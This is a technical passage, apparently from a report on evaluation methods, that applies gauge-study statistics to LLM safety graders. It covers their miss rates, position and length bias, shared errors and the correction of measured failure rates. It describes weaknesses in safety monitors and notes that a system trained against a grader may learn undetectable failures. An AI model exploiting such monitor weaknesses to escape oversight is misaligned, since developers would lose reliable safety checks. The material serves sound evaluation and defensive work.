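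Variances from a logistic model are not comparable with those from a linear one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) modelled whether changes to 100,668 prompts reversed a judge's verdict. The variance among its 972 items was 0.66 and the intraclass correlation was 0.17, which is 0.66 divided by the sum of 0.66 and a noise variance of 3.29. The correlation should not be converted to a %GRR, because the noise variance is fixed by the logistic curve and not measured.

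Case variance is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. If a case passes in every run, the data can't show whether its chance of failing is 1% or one in a million. When nearly all cases always pass, the estimated variance depends heavily on the model's assumption that the cases' log-odds of failing follow a normal distribution.

The third option is to record the judge model's probability for each verdict instead of the verdict. Two cases with flag probabilities of 2% and 45% may both be graded "safe", but the probabilities show that the second is borderline. Ba and colleagues fit a linear model to the log-odds of these probabilities and use the verdicts only for majority votes.

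This works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. If the grader reasons before its verdict, each probability also depends on the reasoning in that run, so the study still needs several runs. Log-odds can also exaggerate unimportant differences. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million is as large on this scale as a change from 9% to 91%, but only the second would affect many verdicts.

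None of these variances shows whether a majority vote will be right. As Feng and colleagues point out, that also depends on whether the verdicts lean towards the correct answer. If a grader flags one unsafe answer in 80% of runs and another in 20%, the run variance is 0.16 for both. But a majority of five runs would flag the first 94% of the time and the second 6%.

### How many failures and borderline cases to include

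The number of known failures in a study limits how low a miss rate it can show. If a grader catches all of n independent failures, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing a miss rate below 5% therefore takes about 60 failures with no misses, and showing one below 2%, the manual's acceptable level, takes about 150. Even a perfect result on the manual's 16 bad parts would have left an upper limit of 17%.

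If 2% of answers fail, experts would have to label about 7,500 randomly sampled answers to find 150 failures. Danila, Steiner and MacKay (2013), in *Assessing a Binary Measurement System With Varying Misclassification Rates*, consider 1,000 random parts, 5% of them bad, with five runs each. If the true miss rate is 5%, the standard error of the estimated miss rate is still about a third of that rate. Extra runs on the same items help less when some failures are harder to detect than others, and not at all if the grader misses the same ones every time.

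Danila and colleagues recommend sampling parts that the gauge has already rejected, because a larger share of them are bad. They get a usable estimate of the miss rate from five runs on each of 100 rejected parts and the pass rate from at least 1,000 past inspections. In *Assessing a binary measurement system*, Severn, Steiner and MacKay reduce the work further by remeasuring rejected parts first and checking only some of them against the reference. The analysis must account for how the parts were selected. An LLM grader may miss one type of failure every time, and that type would never appear among the answers it flags. Some of the known failures should therefore come from other sources, such as testers who try to provoke harmful answers.

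Errors in the reference labels can badly distort a study's estimates. When Danila and colleagues simulated a reference with a fifth of the gauge's error rate, a true miss rate of 10% was estimated at about 16%, and a larger sample did not help. They suggest reversing a label when nearly all the runs contradict it. But an LLM grader can make the same mistake every time, so it is safer to have experts review the case again without seeing the verdicts.

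A study that includes borderline cases can follow Weng and colleagues, who sampled 150 clear and 150 ambiguous cases, enough for at least an 85% chance of detecting a 5-point increase in changed verdicts. They counted a case as ambiguous if its human labels differed under strict and lenient standards. Choosing cases on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts would have exaggerated its noise.

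A reasonable starting point is 150 known failures, 150 borderline cases and 300 clear passes. If the grader flags none of the clear passes, the study can show a false-alarm rate below about 1% on such cases. The study should report results for each group separately, because they are needed to correct a measured failure rate and to estimate how the grader will behave in use. Suppose two runs disagree on 30% of borderline cases and 1% of the others. In a sample that is half borderline cases, they disagree on 15.5% of cases. If only 6% of cases in use are borderline, the disagreement rate in use is 2.7%.

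## Bias, drift and shared mistakes that a gauge study can miss

A gauge study compares a grader's scores with one another, so it can't reveal an error they all share. Finding such an error requires reference cases, which are answers with known correct scores.

### Bias, linearity and stability

The quick guide in AIAG's manual lists bias studies, linearity studies and control charts alongside the methods of a gauge study. According to Phillips's *How to Use a Bias Study* (2014), the manual recommends a further study of bias, linearity or stability when a gauge study leaves doubts about an instrument. Bias is the average reading minus the correct value, and linearity concerns the bias throughout the measuring range (SPC for Excel, *Variable Measurement Systems*). Stability means the instrument behaves the same way over time.

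For a factory study of bias and linearity, PCD&F's *Reducing Risk Through Measurement System Analysis* recommends at least five reference parts spread across the range. One operator measures each part at least five times, in random order. An invented study of a grader with a scale from 0 to 10 might give these results:

| Correct score | Grader's average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
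| 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 7.8 | −1.2 |

The average bias is zero, but the grader scores terrible answers too high. It also shrinks a true gap of 4 points between two systems to 2.8. Because the bias is linear here, subtracting 1.5 from each score and dividing by 0.7 corrects the averages, but the division also makes the random errors about 1.4 times as large.

Five reference cases are too few for a grader. A gauge's bias is much the same for two rods of equal length, but a grader may overrate a fluent answer and underrate a clumsy one of equal quality. If the bias varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average bias over ten cases has a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 points. Using forty cases would reduce the margin to about 0.25 points, but more runs on the same ten cases would hardly narrow it.

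The standards organization ASTM (2022) accepts three kinds of reference value: one based on scientific theory, one assigned by a national or international organization, and one agreed by experts. Most references for graders are the third kind. A developer can also construct answers with known faults, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* did. Each of its 210 science answers contains a random selection of ten checklist points, and plausible but different statements replace some of the missing points. The correct verdicts are therefore known without human labels.

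Claude Haiku 4.5 scored these constructed answers 0.46 points too high on average. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines would help more than subtracting 0.46 from every score. Its error rate would probably be higher on real answers, because the constructed ones repeat the checklist's sentences word for word.

To check stability, a developer can score the same reference cases on a schedule and plot each round's average on a control chart. Suppose there are 50 cases and repeated scores for each case have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The round's average then has a standard deviation of 0.085 points, so the control limits lie about 0.25 points above and below the long-run average. The developer should also compare how the cases rank in each round, because changes in opposite directions cancel in the average.

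Scale AI reports that results from the same test changed by up to 10–15% from one day to the next. Such a change is evidence of drift only if it exceeds the variation within a day. In Zhu and Zhang's replays, waiting a day added almost no variation.

### Consistent verdicts that depend on position

In *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models on three benchmarks. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick the first answer half the time. Position bias is the distance from that 50%.

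| Judge model | Agreement between repeated runs | Position bias | Kappa with correct labels on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge model in the study, yet it favoured the answer in one position in about 69% of its verdicts. A gauge study that always showed the answers in the same order would miss this bias. The same answer would benefit in every run, so the analysis would count the advantage as a real difference between the answers.

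On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report a gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa. Chance agreement of about one third, which they give as the cause, explains only part of this gap. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report values near 0.5. They calculate raw agreement only for pairs where people had a preference. If their kappa also includes ties, that difference explains much of the gap.

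A judge model's accuracy on one benchmark poorly predicted its accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels show which answer is correct.

### Mistakes that judge models share

A gauge study counts a mistake that all the judge models share as signal, as with the preference for long answers in Kishore's simulation. The table gives an invented example in which length has nothing to do with quality:

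| | No length preference | Shared length preference |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance from length | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance from measurement error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reliability in the gauge study | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| %GRR | 58% | 50% |
| Share of variance due to quality | 67% | 50% |

The grader is now worse, even though both of its gauge-study results have improved. Averaging over more judge models would bring the reliability close to 1, but quality would still account for only 67% of the variance.

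How strongly current judge models appear to favour length depends on the measure. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between verdicts and the difference in length for all 21 judge models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) instead padded answers with harmless text and measured a length bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and still about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Padding is the better test because it changes an answer's length but not its content, whereas in ordinary pairs the longer answer may also differ in quality.

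Repeated runs of one judge model also share mistakes. On LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. A majority vote over five runs raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Clustered mistakes can also raise a reliability coefficient. *Three Ways* calculated KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge with no errors would have scored about the same. If Haiku's errors had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered in particular answers, which made the items appear more consistent.

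Another statistic in the paper, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates without correct labels how often pass-or-fail decisions are right. At a pass mark of five points, it was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for the correct verdicts, although Haiku's decisions were right 93% of the time. The statistic treats the checklist as a random sample of possible items and counts chance differences between such samples as error. *Three Ways* recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, to find out what a perfect judge would score.

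### Finding risky cases on which a panel agrees

Ba and colleagues designed their risk score, Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), partly for cases where most of a panel agrees on the wrong answer. It needs no correct labels. The method starts from each judge model's probability that answer A is better than answer B, and divides the log-odds of that probability much as a gauge study divides a score:

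log-odds = responsiveness × panel preference + judge model's lean + effect of the condition + extra effect on this judge model + noise

The conditions are the original prompt and altered versions, such as one with the answers swapped or one with a stricter rubric. For each judge model, SCUR predicts the probability from the other models' responses to the same case. It then calculates three signals:

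- **Uncertainty:** how close the average prediction is to 50%.
- **Mismatch:** how poorly the predictions match the judge models' own probabilities. This signal also rises when the models themselves are unsure.
- **Sensitivity:** how far the estimated effects of the altered conditions would move the probabilities for this case.

The risk score combines three signals, each expressed as a percentile among a set of reference cases. It equals 1 minus the cube root of the product of the three (1 − percentile) values. One case had percentiles of 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, so its risk score was 1 − ∛(0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167) = 0.955. Four of the five judge models chose answer A in that case, but the correct label was B.

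Ba and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing gives 0.5. SCUR averaged 0.702 over five benchmarks, versus 0.673 for the best simpler measure, the uncertainty in the panel's average probability. Where at least 80% of the judge models agreed, SCUR scored highest on all five benchmarks. The strictest test compared two cases only if each judge model had voted the same way on both, so the votes could not help tell the wrong verdict from the right one. In this test, SCUR averaged 0.693 and the simpler measures at most 0.621.

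The improvement is useful but modest, and it varied. On LLMBar cases where the panel was confident, SCUR scored 0.539, close to guessing. Another benchmark had only three to five wrong verdicts in each test of confident cases, too few for a firm result. SCUR also measures the panel's preference, which may be wrong. If every judge model confidently prefers the longer answer under every condition, SCUR gives the case a low risk score. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judge models share biases.

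### When the kind of case changes

A grader's error rate on one kind of case may not hold for another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judge models with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests. The answers came from four language models and covered several types of harm and ways of making the request.

When harmful and harmless answers were equally common, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On answers to plain requests, one judge model was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Another judge model's scores ranked a harmful answer from Llama above a harmless one in only 48% to 64% of comparisons, depending on how the request was made, so moving the threshold for a "harmful" verdict would not have solved the problem. Keeping only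 the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%.

The judge models also often made the same mistakes. On answers that the other three had all misjudged, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would not have changed. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

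These figures understate how accurate the judge models would be in ordinary use. To avoid labelling thousands of obvious refusals, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only answers that a fifth judge model had flagged as harmful, so every harmless answer in the sample was one that a judge had already misclassified. The labellers also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge model that requires usable instructions would appear less accurate. The differences between kinds of answer are stronger evidence than the overall level, and they are a reason to include every important kind in the reference set and to report misses and false alarms for each.

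### Upgrading the judge model

Developers often replace a judge model when a newer version appears. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax in 18 tests. Only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both between Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models. The latest MiniMax model they tested still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

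An upgrade can change the scores in several ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judge models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The changes are in standard deviations of the scores:

| Upgrade | Change in the average | Pattern across the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | More lenient at every level of quality |
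| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not clearly different from zero | 0.80 stricter on weak proposals, 0.43 more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 93% of proposals received the same score |

Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but the gap between the versions reverses as quality rises, which is a linearity problem. Mistral's scores lost resolution, a property that NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* lists with linearity and drift. The new Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but it gave almost every proposal the same score. It would therefore have done well on a repeatability test that reported only the standard deviation between runs. On code reviews, the same model's scores still separated good work from bad, so an upgraded model needs testing on the kind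 of case it will grade.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, using 48 reference proposals, before a new version scores anything important:

1. If more than half the scores have the same value, or the scores barely separate sound cases from flawed ones, do not use the new version.
2. If the old and new versions order the cases less consistently than two passes of either version alone, keep the old version or rescore everything.
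3. If the scores have only shifted, so that more than 10% of cases cross the pass mark, calibrate the new scores against the old ones.

The thresholds were set after much of the data had been seen, then applied to two later upgrades. For the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit indicated that calibration was needed. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on pass or fail in 33% of cases, and calibration reduced this to 19%. That is still high, so a developer should check the calibrated scores on new cases before relying on them.

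### Known-answer tests

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two requirements for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being graded, and should change after a small edit that alters that quality. Consistency tests check only the first requirement, which even a grader that passes everything would meet.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organization RAND that tests LLM graders by using a language model to rewrite existing answers. Some rewrites reverse the correct verdict, while others change only the layout, phrasing or length. The tool also repeats unchanged answers and writes new ones for each level of a scale, which can serve as a linearity test.

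Dev and colleagues tested four judge models on four benchmarks. When a rewrite reversed the correct verdict, the judge models were right 50% of the time on one safety benchmark and 63% on another. These figures are rough because most tests used only about ten source answers. Five correct verdicts out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 81%.

Repeat grading of unchanged copies is essential for telling whether a formatting change affects scores. Adding blank lines to student essays made little difference, since the judge models gave the expected score 35% of the time with the blank lines and 37.5% of the time without them. This result gives little support to Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting disturbs graders more than paraphrasing does. Layout changes may have had a real effect on the safety benchmark HarmBench, where the judges were correct 50% to 62% of the time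 on changed copies and 68% of the time on unchanged ones.

People should check the rewritten cases before using them as references. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts of AI agents' actions into which the tool had tried to insert a violation. On the finished set, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations and the other three judge models missed 2 each.

### Checks to run beside a gauge study

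The sizes and intervals below are reasonable starting points for a grader in regular use. A safety decision that depends on rare failures needs more cases.

| Check | Cases | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and linearity | 50 expert-scored answers, ten at each of five levels | After any change to the judge model, prompt or rubric, and for each new kind of answer |
| Position and length | 50 pairs in both orders; 50 answers with and without padding | After any change to the judge model or prompt |
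| Known answers | 50 edits that should change the verdict, 50 that should not, and unchanged copies | After any change to the judge model or prompt |
| Stability | The same 50 reference cases, scored once | With every evaluation, or weekly if grading is continuous |
| Upgrade audit | About 50 reference cases, scored twice by the old and new versions | Before switching versions |
| Shared mistakes | 100 ordinary verdicts for experts to review, half of them unanimous | Every three months, and when a new system is graded |

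For pass-or-fail grades, the first check uses known failures and acceptable answers instead of the five levels. Experts reviewing the panel's verdicts should judge each answer before seeing the panel's verdict on it. The review also needs a separate sample of unanimous verdicts, because checking only disagreements would miss any mistake that the whole panel makes.

*Reliability without Validity* recommends at least three repeated runs, and a check of position bias whenever agreement between them exceeds 0.95.

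The reference cases should stay private, because a later judge model may have seen published ones in training. In Zhang and Yang's study, the old Qwen model recognized 12% of the proposals and the new one 29%. The gap between the two versions' scores was also larger on recognized proposals, although these were older and had higher scores to begin with. Replacing about a fifth of the cases each year limits this problem. Scoring the old and new cases together once, before retiring the old ones, keeps the control chart comparable from year to year.

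## How much grader error a safety claim can tolerate

A grader can be accurate enough for one safety claim and too inaccurate for another. Suppose a grader checks 300 transcripts and flags none. The developer could claim that a particular transcript is safe, that the system fails less than 1% of the time, or that no failures occurred. These claims are vulnerable to different errors, so no single limit on measurement error, such as the car industry's 10% or 30%, suits them all.

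| Claim | How grader error can make it false | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| This transcript is safe | The grader missed a failure | Sensitivity, and how common failures are among such transcripts |
| The failure rate is below 5% | Misses lower the measured rate, and false alarms raise it | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
| System B is safer than system A | The grader misses more of B's failures than of A's | Both error rates, for each system separately |
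| No failures occurred in 300 cases | The grader missed the failures that did occur | Sensitivity |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, or 100% minus the miss rate.

### How a 1% failure rate becomes 2.88%

Suppose a system fails in 1% of 10,000 answers, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable answers. That makes 288 flags, a measured failure rate of 2.88%, and about 69% of the flags are false. In general:

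measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Even a 2% false-alarm rate has a large effect here because it applies to 99 acceptable answers for every failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true failure rate at which false alarms and misses cancel. This equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which for this grader is 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17%. The grader overstates failure rates below that point and understates those above it.

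The measured rate can therefore be lower than the true rate. If a grader has no false alarms and a sensitivity of 0.5, the measured rate is half the true rate, whatever the true rate is.

Grading more answers doesn't correct the measured rate, which settles at 2.88% instead of the true 1%. A typical 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 3.9% with 1,000 answers and from 2.6% to 3.2% with 10,000, and neither interval contains the true rate. Averaging the flag rate over repeated runs also leaves it at 2.88%.

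### Correcting the measured rate

If the developer knows the two error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests.

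The developer must estimate both error rates from cases that people have labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model found 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The study used these figures to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The false-alarm rate of 3.2% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the same 164 labels would be little help in measuring a failure rate of 1% or 2%. If the model had flagged 3% of cases, the corrected rate would have been negative.

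Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty that includes the labelled cases:

variance = [M(1 − M) ÷ n + (1 − T)² × F(1 − F) ÷ a + T² × S(1 − S) ÷ f] ÷ (S − F)²

M is the measured rate, T the corrected rate, S the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate. The grader has scored n answers, and people have labelled a acceptable answers and f failures. The first term comes from sampling the answers, the second from estimating the false-alarm rate and the third from estimating the sensitivity. For the grader in the example, the formula gives:

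| Answers graded | Acceptable answers labelled | Failures labelled | Standard error of the corrected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 1.09 points |
| 10,000 | 300 | 150 | 0.93 points |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 1.09 points |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 0.67 points |

When failures are rare, nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten labelled failures and ten labelled acceptable answers, to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. For this grader, the best division is about 46 acceptable answers for every failure.

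These results are poor for the amount of work involved. If people labelled 450 randomly chosen answers without a grader, the standard error would be 0.47 points, less than half the figure in the first row. The grader is more useful if people check every answer it flags. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag about 29, and people would confirm 9 of those as failures. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.9% by the sensitivity gives an estimated failure rate of 1%, with a standard error of about 0.33 points. The developer still needs the 150 known failures to estimate the sensitivity, but no longer needs a false-alarm rate.

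*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity is close to the false-alarm rate. If a grader flags 60% of failures and 40% of acceptable answers, the correction divides by 0.2, which multiplies the sampling error by five. A small labelled set can also make sensitivity look perfect. To account for this, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws 200,000 plausible sets of error rates from a Bayesian model, so even a grader that caught every labelled failure gets a range of possible sensitivities.

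The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the labelled cases and the new ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the two sets differ, but this can hold only if both error rates stay the same, as when one set merely contains a larger share of failures. New kinds of case can change the error rates, as they did for the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

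### "This transcript is safe"

The chance that an unflagged transcript is unsafe depends on where it came from. In the example, 10 of the 9,712 unflagged transcripts are failures, or 0.1%. If the transcripts instead came from testers trying to provoke harmful answers, and half were failures, the same grader would leave 5,400 transcripts unflagged, and 500 of those, or 9.3%, would be failures. A developer who blocks only flagged answers might accept the 0.1% rate if the failures were mildly rude answers, but might accept neither rate if they were instructions that could kill someone.

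When a grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the developer can require a score above the pass mark. JCGM (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, calls the gap between the pass mark and this stricter limit a guard band. A common width is two standard deviations of the measurement error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the item, an item that scores exactly at the stricter limit has a 2.3% chance that its true score is below the pass mark. Without a guard band, an item that scores exactly at the pass mark has a 50% chance.

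A guard band can make a noisy grader impractical. Kishore's simulated grader has a standard error of 0.72 points for a single score. With a pass mark of 3 out of 5, the guard band therefore raises the required score to about 4.4, and an answer that deserves a 4 would reach it only 27% of the time. Averaging twelve calls (four wordings with each of three judge models) lowers the required score to about 3.7, and the same answer would pass 82% of the time.

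JCGM assumes that someone has already corrected all significant systematic errors. If the twelve-call grader scores half a point too high, an answer that averages 3.7 has a 29% chance of deserving less than a 3, compared with 2.3% without that bias.

When a measurement is used to accuse someone, the guard band goes on the other side of the limit. In one of JCGM's examples, police measure speed with an uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, so they issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. A company that suspends customers over flagged conversations could likewise suspend them only when the grader's score is past the limit by a guard band, while still blocking borderline answers.

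### "The failure rate is below 5%"

Suppose a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time, and the measured rate is 3%. The upper confidence limit is the measured rate plus 1.645 standard errors. This limit stays below 5% only if the standard error for the whole evaluation is less than 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.2 percentage points.

Sampling 1,000 cases uses 0.54 points. Since variances add, the grader can use √(1.22² − 0.54²), or about 1.1 points. The budget shrinks quickly as the measured rate approaches the limit:

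| Measured rate | Standard error allowed | Used by sampling 1,000 cases | Left for the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.82 points | 0.44 points | 1.77 points |
| 3% | 1.22 points | 0.54 points | 1.09 points |
| 3.5% | 0.91 points | 0.58 points | 0.70 points |
| 4% | 0.61 points | 0.62 points | Nothing |

At 4%, 1,000 cases would be too few to support the claim even with a perfect grader. At 3%, increasing the sample to 10,000 cases raises the allowable grader error only from 1.09 to 1.20 points, so by then it is better to spend money on improving the grader.

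Suppose the failure rates measured by different judge models have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the claim has to hold for other judge models, the error from using a single judge exceeds the budget. Adding questions wouldn't help, because the judge's severity affects its grades on all of them. Averaging four judges with independent errors lowers the standard deviation to 1 point and leaves about 0.4 points for other sources of error.

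Correcting for misses and false alarms also uses up the budget. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a corrected rate of 3% implies a raw flag rate of 4.64%, and sampling alone uses 0.76 points. With 150 labelled failures, the developer needs about 265 labelled acceptable answers to stay within the total of 1.2 points, and that would leave nothing for differences between judge models.

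Any uncorrected bias must be subtracted from the 2-point gap before dividing by 1.645. If the grader might understate the failure rate by 1 point, the allowed standard error falls from 1.22 to 0.61 points. After accounting for the sampling error from 1,000 cases, only 0.28 points remain for the grader's random error. A grader with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 0.6 would measure a true failure rate of 5% as 3%, so the system would already be at the limit, however small the standard error was.

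The 2 percentage points between the measured 3% and the permitted 5% are a guard band for a rate. The developer should set the band's width, the judge models and the wordings in writing before seeing any results. JCGM calls such a written rule for accounting for measurement uncertainty a decision rule.

### "System B is safer than system A"

If the grader has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on both systems, the false alarms mostly cancel in the comparison, and the measured difference is the true difference times (sensitivity − false-alarm rate). With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.76. The measured gap has the correct sign but needs more cases to reach significance.

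Unequal error rates can do much more damage:

| | True failure rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 0.90 | 2% | 5.5% |
| B fails half as often | 2% | 0.90 | 2% | 3.8% |
| B fails as often, but less obviously | 4% | 0.45 | 2% | 3.7% |
| B fails half as often, but causes more false alarms | 2% | 0.90 | 3.8% | 5.5% |

The second and third rows look almost the same from the flags alone, although B is safer than A in only one of them. In the last row, B's real improvement doesn't show up in the flags. Sensitivity could fall if the developer trained B to avoid the same grader's flags, because B might learn to fail in ways the grader doesn't detect. False alarms could rise if B discusses dangers more openly when it refuses.

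*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that a developer can reuse one labelled set for several systems only by assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for each system. Using separate labelled sets avoids that assumption but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a developer grades 1,000 answers from each of two systems, A and B, where B is truly safer, and the corrected difference is 2 points. If each labelled set contains 300 acceptable answers and 150 failures, the standard error is about 1.1 points with one shared set and 1.7 points with separate sets. Both are too large for a firm conclusion. A developer could start with separate sets and pool them only if the samples are large enough to rule out a difference in error rates that would matter.

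When separate sets cost too much, the developer can at least work out how much error would reverse the result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does this for three comparisons between conditions with 300 cases each. The measured differences were 2.3, 7.0 and −16.7 points. If the rate in each condition could be wrong by 5 points in either direction, a difference could be wrong by 10, so only the third would be sure to keep its sign. Reducing the differences to zero would have taken 7, 21 and 50 changed labels, respectively. The 5-point allowance is illustrative rather than measured, but the calculation is easy to repeat with other values.

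### "No failures occurred in 300 cases"

If a grader flags none of 300 independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. The true failure rate could be higher because the grader misses some failures. Dividing by the sensitivity gives the limit on the true rate:

| Sensitivity | 95% upper limit on the true failure rate | Cases without a flag needed for a limit of 1% |
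|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 333 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 600 |
| 0.2 | 5.0% | 1,500 |

The absence of flags is good evidence that the grader rarely raises false alarms, but no evidence that it would detect a failure, because a grader that passes everything would also produce no flags.

The developer usually has only an estimate of sensitivity. If the grader caught 8 of 16 known failures, its true sensitivity could be as low as 28%, which raises the upper limit from 2% to about 3.6%. The developer can be at least 90% confident in this limit, because each of the two estimates behind it has a 5% chance of being too optimistic.

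*Catching One in Five* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and Lei of the company Lumivate, examines the built-in checks of a real agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction formula can't recover the true rate from this result. With no flags, it gives zero or a negative number. Dividing by the gate's sensitivity gives no useful limit either, because there is no evidence that the gate can detect these defects.

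The judge model had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described trouble with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 counted against brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

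Zhang and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about what judge models can detect, but they give a strong reason to test the entire grader. Running a few known failures through the complete system, including the final verdict, would have exposed the missing connection. Without such a test, a developer can claim only that the grader flagged none of the 300 cases.

### The AILuminate analysis

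Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates how much the choice of grader adds to the uncertainty in results from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. The paper's framework, Total Evaluation Error, uses generalizability theory's methods for splitting variance and planning studies. It separates errors that shrink with more data from those that depend on the researcher's choices, such as which judge model to use.

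Messing collected four systems' answers to 36 prompts, three from each of twelve hazard categories. Excluding three refusals left 141 items. Three judge models graded each item under five wordings and three temperatures, eight times per combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

In this analysis, the judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average, their interaction with the items for 16.7%, and wording for under 0.5%. An April 2026 draft divided the variance of single verdicts instead, and there the interaction was the largest component, at 43.9%. Averaging over many items shrinks the variance from the interaction but not from differences in the judge models' severity, which probably explains much of the change.

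In the safety application and another in which judge models rated ideology, standard errors based only on the spread of the items under one judge model and one wording were 53% to 70% too small. An error that large could determine whether the claim about a 5% limit holds. If the sampling standard error of 0.54 points were 53% too small, the real standard error would be about 1.15 points, just inside the budget of 1.2, but if it were 70% too small, the real one would be 1.8 points and the claim would fail.

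Using three judge models and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight runs, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and cut the error by only another 3%. Both versions of the paper find wording unimportant here, but the April draft recommends adding items first, while the later version recommends adding judge models before items.

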